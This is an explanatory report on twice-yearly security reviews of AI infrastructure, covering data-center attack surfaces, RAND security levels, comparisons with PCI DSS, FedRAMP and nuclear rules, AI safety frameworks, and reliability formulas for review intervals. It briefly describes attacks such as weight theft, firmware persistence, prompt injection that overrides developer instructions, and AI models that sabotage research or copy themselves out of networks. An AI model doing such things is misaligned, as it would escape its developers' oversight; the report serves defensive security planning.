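# Twice-yearly security reviews of AI infrastructure: retiring weak practices, adding new ones and keeping unfixed flaws private

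## What a security review of AI infrastructure covers

A security review of AI infrastructure is a scheduled examination of the rules, tools and routines a company uses to protect the machines that train and run its AI models. These are the company's security practices, which standards bodies call controls. Reviewers decide whether to keep, change or drop each practice and whether the company needs new ones. The reviews take place every six months. In this report, "bi-annual" means twice a year, not every two years.

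A company that adopts twice-yearly security reviews must decide which practices to retire and which to add, what to do if attackers begin to exploit a flaw months before the next review, and whom to tell about the findings and when. Disclosure needs care because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help a thief as much as it helps the engineers.

### From the building to the model weights

The most valuable thing in the infrastructure is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in one or more files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. A thief also avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), an American research organization, compared a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 with an estimated half a cent or less for the finished model to process a thousand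 tokens, roughly 750 words.

Companies produce and keep model weights in clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divide the computing side of a data center into zones for computation, storage, outside access and management. They leave the building, its power and its cooling to a separate NIST effort, although an attacker who reaches the cooling system can stop the whole site. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes attacks that are harder to notice. Attackers can work out encryption keys by measuring the power that hardware draws or the electromagnetic signals it gives off. They can also tamper with cables or cooling equipment before installation.

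The racks hold accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic for training models and for inference, which means running a finished model. Fast memory beside each chip holds the model's weights while it runs. If the operator does not clear that memory after a job, the next customer on a shared chip may be able to read what remains. Researchers have also badly damaged a model's accuracy with "Rowhammer" attacks on GPUs, in which rapid access to one part of memory flips bits in another.

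Firmware is the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system, starting a machine and controlling its parts. Guo and Tomlinson count it among the most significant threats to an AI data center. Much of their concern is with the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server that lets administrators switch the server on and off, change its start-up settings and update its firmware. An intruder who takes over the controller can do the same, and can also plant code that survives wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system.

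Very fast links connect the chips within a rack and the racks to one another, while a separate management network connects to the controllers. An attacker can send stolen weights out over either network. IAPS points out that files of several terabytes are impossible to memorize and hard to move unnoticed, which makes the outgoing connection a good place to watch for theft. Companies that train one model at several sites also send data over long-distance lines, where an attacker may intercept it.

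A scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns jobs to machines. It is an obvious target for sabotage because a single failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Kubernetes runs each program in an isolated environment called a container, and a malicious program that escapes its container can reach the host machine and the data of other programs running on it. Storage holds the training data, the copies of the model that engineers save during training, and the finished weights. An attacker with access to storage can steal all three, or add poisoned examples to the training data to alter the resulting model.

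Inference servers accept public requests through a gateway, so outsiders can attack them without breaking in. Attackers can send requests that take enough computation to slow the service or make it fail, hide instructions in a prompt to override the developer's, or collect enough of the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation.

Every layer of the infrastructure has accounts. An administrator or contractor can copy, change or delete anything their credentials give them access to. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as insiders. Securing the storage system doesn't protect what staff know, such as training methods and design know-how, which can leak in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 routes of attack for stealing this knowledge and reports that the experts consulted worried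 most about those involving people.

### Security levels

Because AI infrastructure can be attacked in so many ways, a company has to say which attackers it means to stop. Most of the field now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprints the definitions.

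| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough size of the operation | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in routine operations | 100 people, with state resources | A year | $10 million |
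| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they start with access, and RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

RAND also drew up a benchmark set of practices for each level, building on the level below. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defense, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 practices would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An "SL4" label is therefore much less reliable than an "SL2" label.

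No company publishes its level, so statements about where the industry stands are estimates. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), a leader of a cross-industry group working toward SL5, guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A year or so later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed them broadly at SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Its main example was Anthropic, which lets only approved programs run and limits how much data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in the network rather than in hardware, as RAND's SL4 benchmark requires. The two estimates are consistent with slow improvement, but they come from different people who used no common measure.

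Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, as the commentator Zvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but SL5 is further off. RAND called SL5 impossible in 2024, and a year later Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced AI systems while defending them against the most capable states. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks. Most of the effort went into measuring how much the security measures reduced productivity, and the company postponed matching physical protections in favor of other work.

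A single level can also hide weaknesses in individual practices. In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured a content management system, which revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model early. Later that month it accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code. RAND's benchmark has companies monitor their configurations from SL2 upward. A company can meet SL3 in most respects and still fail on a practice two levels below that of the attackers it worries about, which is a reason to examine practices one by one.

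### How a review differs from a scan, a test and an audit

Companies already check their security in several ways, and the half-yearly review uses the results. The most routine check is the vulnerability scan, in which a program compares the software and settings on each machine with a catalog of known flaws. Scans cost little and can run every day, but they miss flaws that aren't in the catalog and machines they don't reach. For example, a scan confined to company servers would have missed the flaw that began the breach of the password manager LastPass. The flaw was in a media program on an employee's personal computer, and the program's maker had fixed it more than two years earlier.

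Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems. In red-teaming, a more ambitious form of this testing, the testers may pose as insiders or try to enter the building. A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but the company learns less from a failed attempt because the testers had limited time and tried only some of the possible routes.

Certification auditors compare what a company does with a written standard. Guo and Tomlinson object that traditional audits cover a single moment, while AI systems change continually, and they want to replace these audits with automatic records. Even with more frequent evidence, a company would still pass if its staff followed every practice the standard requires, including any that no longer stop attackers.

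The review is left to decide whether a practice is still worth the effort. Anthropic's work on model behavior provides an example. The company had been checking samples of its training data for conflicts with the principles it sets for its models, but it stopped doing this routinely after finding that the check caught nothing its existing reviews had missed. A later re-run again flagged nothing. An auditor would have had no complaint about the check, and a penetration tester would have had no reason to look at it. Dropping a check that finds nothing is risky, because the check may be redundant or may be failing to detect problems, and running it again does not show which.

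Reviewers also have to look at all the layers together. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security does not help against a bribed employee or protect a second copy of the weights left on a poorly guarded server.

### What reviewers find, and how secret it should be

Many findings are vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers or researchers discover before a fix exists, so named because the vendor has had zero days to deal with it. After the vendor releases a fix, or patch, a system remains vulnerable until its owner installs it. This delay is called the patch gap, and it can last for years. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems through flaws that had become public between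 2010 and 2012.

How much secrecy a finding needs depends on who can fix it and how long the fix takes. If reviewers find a flaw in a server controller made by another company, they cannot rewrite the vendor's firmware, and every other customer has the same flaw. They usually tell the vendor privately and agree on an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. Publishing early would help attackers exploit the flaw against all the customers at once. But if the flaw is never disclosed, those customers cannot protect themselves, and someone else may find it anyway, especially now that AI models find zero-days too.

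A flaw in a service that the company hosts is easier to handle, because one repair protects every user. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the path had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it found out. Nobody took model weights or customer data. In such a case secrecy protects users only for hours, because the details are of little use to attackers after the repair. Customers may then have good reason to want those details.

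A review sometimes finds that a practice is missing or has failed. For example, nobody cancels the accounts of people who leave, or staff have stopped checking an alarm. With no vendor to notify or patch to wait for, the company has to change its own habits. Until it does, it may need a compensating practice, which is a substitute protection such as a temporary block on the affected accounts. It should keep the names of the exposed systems private during that time, but it can share the general lesson sooner, since other companies may well have the same habit.

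Design weaknesses take months or years to remove. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the highest security level, describes one in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. These chips depend on a protected area of the server's ordinary processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, whereas SL5 would require the accelerator to do both itself. New hardware security features take years to develop, so buyers have to press the manufacturer long before they need them. Buyers can hardly do that in secret, and an embargo of several years probably wouldn't hold. A company can still keep private where it relies on the weak design and how it compensates. Anthropic does something similar with its public safety roadmap. It blacks out some passages, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, and shares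 the full text with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

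## How existing rules schedule reviews and protect their findings

Few security rules require a company to reconsider every practice, and none of the main rules for AI companies requires it twice a year. Yearly reviews are the norm. The payment-card industry comes closest, requiring businesses to repeat certain checks every six months. Regulators in older industries have had years to work out how much of a security inspection to publish, while AI companies and their regulators have only recently taken up the question.

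### Rules from other industries

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, writes the standard, and the card brands and banks enforce it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US government agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and inspects their security. In Britain, the Bank of England and other financial regulators use CBEST, a program in which hired testers attack a bank's live systems the way real attackers would.

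| Regime | Regular reviews | What brings a review forward | Who sees the findings | What the public sees | Can a company drop a practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Full assessment yearly; some checks every three or six months | A significant change to systems, data flows or suppliers | The company, its assessor, and the card brands or banks that request the report | Card brands' lists of compliant service providers | Only by meeting the same objective another way |
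| FedRAMP | Monthly vulnerability scans; yearly outside assessment | A significant change to the service | The provider, its assessor, FedRAMP and the agencies using the service | A list of authorized services | No general right; the required set depends on the service's risk level |
| US nuclear plants | Each part of the security program every two years; mock attacks every three | Changes that could weaken security, or poor performance | The operator and the NRC | Enforcement actions, without details of security weaknesses | Yes, if the security plan stays as effective |
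| CBEST | Regulators schedule the tests | An incident, or a regulator's request | The tested firm and its regulators | Common weaknesses, without firms' names | Not covered; CBEST is a test |

The FedRAMP and nuclear entries describe long-standing rules, which the US government has been overhauling since 2025.

PCI DSS is the best example of a working half-yearly schedule. Every six months, a company must review the configuration of its firewalls and other network controls to confirm that they are still relevant and effective. Without this check, exceptions pile up. For example, an engineer may open a connection for a project and leave it open after the project ends, so anyone who finds it can use it. Companies must also review user accounts and access rights every six months, which catches people who have left or changed jobs. Service providers that wall off card data from the rest of their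 network must also have testers try to get past that separation every six months and after any change to how it is done, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) defines "every six months" as at least once every 180 to 184 days, or on the same day of every sixth month, so a company can't hold one review in January and the next in December. A late check does not automatically count as a failure if the company has a process for noticing missed dates, finds out why it missed this one, carries out the check as soon as possible and keeps a record. A company that had no such process and forgot the check fails the requirement until it sets one up, restarts the schedule and completes the check at least once. AI companies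 could sensibly copy this approach, because a security team handling a serious incident may have good reason to postpone a review, whereas a team that misses one without noticing has probably stopped doing them.

Some PCI DSS checks are also required after a "significant change". A company must at least consider whether a change is significant when it adds or replaces equipment, alters how card data moves, changes the boundary of the protected network, modifies supporting systems such as logging, or switches suppliers. An AI company does several of these things all the time. If it added servers every week and each addition triggered a full review, the reviewers would never finish. The rule for service providers is more practical because a change to the network wall requires a new test of the wall only.

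For some tasks, the standard requires only that a company act "periodically". The company chooses the interval and must justify it with a written risk analysis. When a practice fails between assessments, the Council advises companies to restore it, find the cause, deal with any security problems that arose while it was down, prevent a repeat and watch it more closely for a time. An AI company that found its monitor for outgoing network traffic had been off for a week would need to take the same steps, and especially to check what left the network during that week.

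Assessors can rarely examine every machine, so they take samples. The Council requires them to choose the samples independently of the company and to pick different ones for each assessment, because problems in machines outside the sample could otherwise go unnoticed for years. A half-yearly review of a large AI cluster has the same difficulty, because staff who know which racks are always inspected might keep those in good order and neglect the others.

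PCI DSS treats the result of an assessment differently from the evidence behind it. The full Report on Compliance is sensitive, as are network diagrams, system configurations and methods for managing encryption keys. The Attestation of Compliance, a formal statement of the result, is not sensitive, and the Council expects service providers to share it with their customers. Customers can also ask for relevant parts of the full report, and the provider may black out confidential details. Assessors must keep what they learn private unless the law compels them to reveal it. AI companies could similarly give customers a signed result and keep the details of weak points inside the company.

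### Rules for removing a practice

A company under PCI DSS can't drop a required practice just because it considers the practice useless. If a genuine technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written, it may use a compensating practice, which an assessor must review every year. A company with mature risk management can instead design its own way of meeting the objective behind most requirements, as long as the protection is at least as good. The assessor must then devise a test for the new method. The extra work for both sides probably discourages companies from replacing a practice that is only slightly worse than the alternative.

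Changing the standard itself takes much longer. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Standards Development Policy* (2026), the Council reviews its standards "as needed", and major revisions pass through several committees and a vote by an advisory board drawn from across the industry. The Council published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022 but kept version 3.2.1 in force alongside it until the end of March 2024. Two years is reasonable for shops that must replace payment systems, but it would be far too long for an AI company to keep relying on a practice that attackers had learned to defeat.

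The Council has started on the next version. Its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited comments on the current text from June 3 to July 20, 2026. According to the *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1* announcement, participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to download the document.

The clearest written procedure for removing security practices comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which maintains a baseline of practices for open-source projects. Its *OSPS Baseline Maintenance Process* has the maintainers evaluate the whole set at least once a year. Anyone who wants to remove a practice, add one or change its meaning must document the proposal, and a majority of the maintainers must approve it. Earlier versions remain available, so readers can see what changed. The process doesn't specify what evidence would justify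 a removal.

NIST handles removal similarly in SP 800-53, its catalog of security practices and the basis for much American security regulation. When NIST withdraws a practice, it keeps the old number in the catalog and usually points readers to the practice that absorbed it, so someone who finds the old number in a contract can still look up what happened to it. But many withdrawals merge overlapping entries, so the list of withdrawn practices is a poor guide to which ones failed to stop attackers.

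A nuclear operator has long been able to change its security plan without the NRC's prior approval, but only if the change does not make the plan less effective. An operator that wants to remove a guard post therefore has to show that the site will be as safe without it. The mock attacks give operators and inspectors at least some evidence, because they can see how far an attacking team gets. AI companies could use the same test in a half-yearly review, but they would need their own trials in place of the mock attacks.

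The NRC also learns about problems between scheduled inspections. According to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of American security rules, the agency collects performance indicators and reports of security events from operators, then directs more inspections at plants with repeated or serious trouble.

The NRC names plants that it has penalized but withholds the details of their security weaknesses. Under CBEST, British regulators publish weaknesses found in several tests without naming the firms. A bank's customers learn little from that, but security staff at other banks can check their own systems for the same problems. The British approach would be harder to apply to AI. If only a handful of companies run the largest clusters, readers might guess which one had a weakness from the description alone, so the regulator would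 have to wait for repairs before publishing or write in very general terms.

### Standards for AI data centers

Many practices in the older security standards would still help AI companies if applied unchanged, but the standards were written for ordinary data centers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, compared widely used standards with the needs of a data center where one company trains its own models. Much of the security effort in an ordinary data center goes into inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves, but in a training cluster enormous volumes of data pass between the chips, over links that offer no convenient place for inspection. Existing standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training.

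The foundation concludes that companies must either treat their clusters like traditional data centers or improvise their own practices. It recommends that, until a dedicated standard exists, companies start from the NIST catalog's high-impact set and add an overlay, a document that adapts existing practices to a particular kind of system. An overlay lets a company keep the parts of its security program that already work, but it has the same gaps as the catalog, including those about timing.

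Thiergart and colleagues take this approach in their SL5 draft. The first version, from March 2026, covers only part of what SL5 requires. They began with measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new hardware, so that companies could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Later revisions will connect the draft to existing government requirements for highly sensitive systems, including FedRAMP's strictest level. Those revisions will probably also cover in more detail AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network. The first draft has no specific measures against this threat.

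The SL5 draft sets exact times for some requirements but not others. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material sits in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. The draft sets no such number for reviewing the list of programs that may run beside the model weights, which is one of its most important protections. NIST's original text requires companies to review the list as often as each organization decides, and the SL5 draft doesn't narrow this. One company could review its list every month and another every three years, and both could meet the requirement as written. The rule for reviewing how much risk each job carries also sets no frequency. A half-yearly review would give companies a common date for such reviews, although a list of approved programs probably needs review more often.

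The draft's backers also want companies to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding they need it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the goal as three to six months. If a half-yearly review found that a company's models now justified SL5, the protection could in theory be running by the next review, but only if the company had already done the slow work on buildings and hardware.

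NIST is working on its own standards. Guo and Tomlinson intend their draft as groundwork for later guidelines, and private companies may use it voluntarily. The comment period ended on September 25, 2026, while work continued on a framework for the whole site. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced a July workshop to collect views on these plans and listed talks on a standards framework from CAISI, its AI center; a RAND standard for SL3; the SL5 overlay; and a separate SL5 project that adapts American rules for secure government rooms. AI companies may soon have several standards to choose from, and a company that adopts more than one will have to reconcile their schedules.

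NIST can change its catalog of practices between major revisions. In August 2025, NIST (2025) released version 5.2.0 in response to an executive order, with changes about software updates and patches. According to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, the release did not change the baselines, which are the lists of practices that systems at each level of risk should have. A company that follows a baseline exactly may therefore miss a practice that NIST has already added to the catalog. Reviewers should check the catalog twice a year, even if their auditors do not.

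The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a specification for computing platforms that host AI. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes its requirements for access, data protection, recovery and tamper-resistant logs. For example, a platform must prohibit remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine, and should isolate users who share a chip from one another. An assessor can check these properties at any time, but a company still has to decide how often to check them and what to do if a required property no longer gives much protection.

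*Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, published by the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, calls for companies that supply AI models to review their audit policies at least once a year or after significant changes. This is a review of the policy for auditing, so a company could complete it without testing any servers.

### Laws and company policies

Laws and policies written specifically for advanced AI mostly regulate the framework in which a developer explains how it will judge the dangers of its models and what protections it will apply, including security for model weights. The developer must revisit this framework on a schedule. The European Union's version is a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's is a law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

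| Rule | Regular review | What brings a review forward | Who sees more than the public | What the public sees | Can a company drop a practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Framework at least yearly; reports on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | Grounds to believe that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, is no longer adequate | The EU's AI Office | Where needed, a summary without details that would weaken security or reveal business secrets | Yes, if an alternative meets the same objective |
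| California SB 53 | Framework at least yearly | The company describes its own triggers | The company keeps the full text for five years | The framework, with an explanation of what is missing | Yes, but it must publish and justify a material change to the framework within 30 days |
| Google DeepMind's framework | At least yearly | Nearly the same as the EU Code | The company's governance bodies | The framework | Yes, by updating its protections after an assessment |

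The six-month reports make the EU Code the closest thing to a half-yearly rule for AI. They describe a model's risks and the protections around it, so they could reveal an out-of-date security measure. A company does not have to update the report if, for instance, the model has not changed since the last one. That exception makes sense for risks that come from the model's abilities, but less so for theft, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same.

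The Code's security chapter first requires each company to set a goal by stating which attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code then lists specific measures, but a company may replace one with another that achieves the same objective. This gives its reviewers more freedom than a fixed checklist would, but the company has to explain why each substitute is good enough.

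*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the part of SB 53 that requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework. The law requires them to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. They may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Readers can then at least tell a redaction about network defenses from one about business plans.

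SB 53 also affects how a company retires a practice. Suppose a company has promised in its framework to keep model weights on an isolated network, and its reviewers decide that another protection works better. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons. Replacing an obscure firewall setting would not trigger this duty, because the framework would not mention it. A company that writes a vaguer framework has to announce fewer changes, but the public learns less from it.

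New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely. It too calls for a yearly review of the framework and allows redactions. The White House also has a framework for testing advanced models before release but has not published the text.

The companies' own policies follow a similar schedule. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. All twelve policies had some provision for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, provides for a review at least once a year. In early 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy METR examined with a third version, which calls for a public risk report every three to six months.

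Google DeepMind's update clause, quoted in full in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is more detailed. The company will assess whether the framework still suits the risks and, separately, whether it has been following the framework. Its evidence may include research, test results, information from other companies and its own record of compliance. Afterwards it may change its tests or protections, and internal governance bodies will review the result. Keeping the two assessments separate is useful for a security review, because a good practice that staff ignore needs a different remedy from a bad one that they follow. But the company judges itself on both points. The evaluation gave it only 10 percent for its use of external auditors, because the framework mentions outside expertise tentatively and does not mention independent outside review.

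### What the texts leave open

These documents set dates for reviews but give reviewers little help in making decisions. PCI DSS gives the most help by requiring firewall configurations to be relevant and effective, but an auditor and an engineer could disagree about what either word means. The AI frameworks are vaguer. Under their update clauses, a company may update its protections after an assessment, but the clauses don't specify how much evidence it needs before removing one. Reviewers could drop a costly practice because it had caught nothing in six months, and the rules would rarely help them judge whether that was a mistake.

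The provisions for early review have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind will act sooner than planned if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework has been "materially undermined". A newly exploited vulnerability in one brand of server may or may not meet that test, and the clause sets no deadline for responding even if it does. That may be acceptable for a document about long-term risks, but engineers protecting a running cluster need a much faster procedure. Federal agencies have one for exploited vulnerabilities, set out in a separate patching directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

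Few of the rules say when a secret finding should stop being secret. PCI DSS allows a company to protect its assessment report indefinitely. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted passages for five years but doesn't require them to publish those passages afterward. None of these rules sets a timetable for an AI company to tell other companies about a shared weakness, even though researchers who find flaws in commercial software commonly work to disclosure deadlines. A company that wants to release findings after repair will therefore have to write its own rule, preferably before it has an embarrassing finding.

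### Whether companies follow the rules

A written requirement is also weak evidence of what a company does. The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, including PCI DSS, FedRAMP and the nuclear rules. The researchers found that a regime needs a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and some means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

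The evidence on independent checks is the most relevant to a company that plans to review itself. The US Department of Defense at first let its contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some contractors that had declared compliance lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and that others managed vulnerabilities badly. The department later required many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Health regulators enforcing HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, also relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years. When they began auditing, they found that many organizations that had said they complied lacked basic protections.

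Outside checks can fail too. Mitch and colleagues cite research which found that some of the scanners companies use to help prove compliance with PCI DSS did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. An AI company should therefore test its scanners during the half-yearly review, for instance by planting a known flaw and checking whether the scanner detects it.

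Regulators also run short of staff. FedRAMP was slow to authorize new cloud services, and some agencies responded by using services that it had not approved. The office that enforces HIPAA lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. Similarly, if a company schedules more reviews than its staff can handle, reviewers may approve practices they have barely examined, or engineers may find ways around the process. This is a reason to examine the most important practices thoroughly twice a year, even if some minor ones must wait.

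Requirements can also become outdated. For more than a decade, the Department of Homeland Security did not review or update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. The rules did give plants some flexibility by setting 18 objectives and letting each site choose how to meet them. RAND gives the example of a university building that contains dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, but requiring controlled access would let the university put better locks on the building. Flexible rules make it easier to retire a practice, but they depend on inspectors who can tell a good substitute from an inadequate one. Fixed rules are easier to enforce, but also easier to follow mechanically. One expert told the researchers that companies can treat compliance as a box to check and assume they are secure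 once they finish.

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to apply these lessons to AI. Under the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet government standards. Inspectors would visit, government testers would try to break in, and developers would file risk reports every quarter. The researchers rate this option highest for security and likely compliance, and expect it to burden companies most. The government could instead make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, as it does for cloud services. That would spare companies that don't want federal business, but the rules wouldn't cover them, and demanding standards might discourage others from selling to agencies.

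The other two proposals give industry a larger role. In one, companies could form a group that certifies its own members, using outside assessors and a public registry. Companies know the technology well and might take their own rules more seriously, but a voluntary group may keep its requirements mild to attract members. In the other, companies could continue to regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence about attackers and break-in tests. This would cost them the least, and the researchers expect it to achieve the least. A half-yearly review could operate under any of the four proposals, but under self-regulation a company that skipped its review might face no consequence, and outsiders might never know.

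These ratings are judgments based on the case studies and 17 interviews, and relatively few of the interviewees worked at AI companies. The researchers could not determine which regime produces the best security because too little is public about how well the regulated companies perform. Secrecy is partly responsible, since outsiders can't compare the findings of a private assessment report with later break-ins. A regulator that keeps such reports may be the only one able to tell whether its rules work.

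## Models of how often to review and how long to keep a flaw secret

Mathematical models can give a company some help in setting its own review dates and secrecy periods. Reliability engineers have worked out how long a failure goes unnoticed when only an inspection reveals it. Economists and legal scholars have modeled how publishing a flaw changes what vendors, users and attackers do. Nobody built these models for AI companies, and some of their assumptions fit badly, especially when a company repairs its own hosted systems and has no outside users who need to install the fix.

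### How long a failure stays hidden

Some equipment gives no sign when it fails. A valve meant to stop a tank from overfilling may jam, and nobody notices until the tank overfills or an engineer tests the valve. Many security practices fail in the same way. For example, a broken alarm on outgoing network traffic looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe such equipment by the average share of time it is out of action between tests. For a security practice, let r be the average number of failures per year and T the number of years between checks. Assume that failures strike at a constant rate, and that every check finds them and staff repair them at once. The chance that the practice still works t years after a check is then e^(−rt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Averaging this chance over the whole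 interval gives the share of time the practice works. Subtracting that from 1 gives the share of time it is broken:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, derive a formula for larger systems that reduces to this one for a single component. When rT is small, the single-component result is close to rT/2, because a failure can happen at any point between checks and so goes unnoticed for about half the interval on average.

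Suppose a practice fails once every five years on average, so r = 0.2.

| Time between checks | Share of time broken | Estimate from rT/2 | Days broken per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9 |
| Six months | 4.8% | 5% | 18 |
| One year | 9.4% | 10% | 34 |
| Two years | 17.6% | 20% | 64 |

A company with 100 such practices would have about five broken at any moment if it checked them every six months, and about nine if it checked them yearly.

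The 0.2 is an illustration, but a company can estimate its own rate by dividing the number of failures it finds in its reviews by the number of practice-years they cover. Brissaud and colleagues do this for oxygen sensors in a fire-prevention system. In their example, tests reveal 51 failures in 96 sensor-years, or roughly one failure per sensor every two years. A company that found 20 failures among 100 practices in a year would get r = 0.2.

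The share of time a practice is broken measures danger well if attacks come at random moments, but attackers who can test the defenses will wait until the practice fails. With half-yearly reviews, the example practice has a 9.5% chance of failing between one review and the next. When a review finds it broken, it will have been broken for about three months on average. An attacker who tries the same route every week would have plenty of time to exploit the failure.

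The formula also assumes that a check finds every failure. Brissaud and colleagues examine a system of six sensors, at least two of which must work. Engineers fully test the sensors once a year. Every three months, they run a partial test that detects 42% of failures. The partial tests cut the average chance that the system is out of action from about 1% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement depends on having spare sensors, and the same tests would cut the time a single practice spends broken by only about 30%. Daily scans resemble partial tests, so they can't fully replace a thorough half-yearly review. More frequent reviews also won't help with failures that the review itself can't detect.

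A practice also stays broken while it is being repaired. To account for this, Lundteigen and Rausand add the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. If repairs take a month, the example practice is broken for a further 1.7% of the time, which raises the total with half-yearly reviews from 4.8% to about 6.5%. Lundteigen and Rausand leave out this term when the plant shuts down safely during repairs. An AI company could likewise take the affected system offline, or reduce the danger with a compensating practice.

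Companies usually have more than one layer of defense. If two independent layers each fail at a rate of 0.2 per year and reviewers check both on the same day every six months, both are broken at once about 0.3% of the time. Checking them three months apart lowers this to about 0.2% with no extra checks, because at least one layer has always been checked within the past three months. A half-yearly review therefore shouldn't cover every layer in the same week.

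But layers are rarely independent. Two may rely on the same account system, so that one mistake disables both. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the time with both layers broken rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example with three components, shared causes account for about 87% of the time the system is out of action. Reviewers may gain more by looking for what the layers have in common than by checking each layer more often.

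### Weighing failures against the cost of reviews

More frequent checks take more staff time. Let c be the cost of one check, and L the loss a company expects for each year that a practice is broken. The yearly cost of checking is c/T, and the expected yearly loss is about L × rT/2. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / (rL))

With r = 0.2, a six-month interval is best when L is 40 times c. If a check costs $10,000, L is an expected loss of $400,000 for each year the practice is broken. The best interval would be three months if the loss were four times as large, and a year if it were a quarter as large. Because of the square root, misjudging the loss by a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two.

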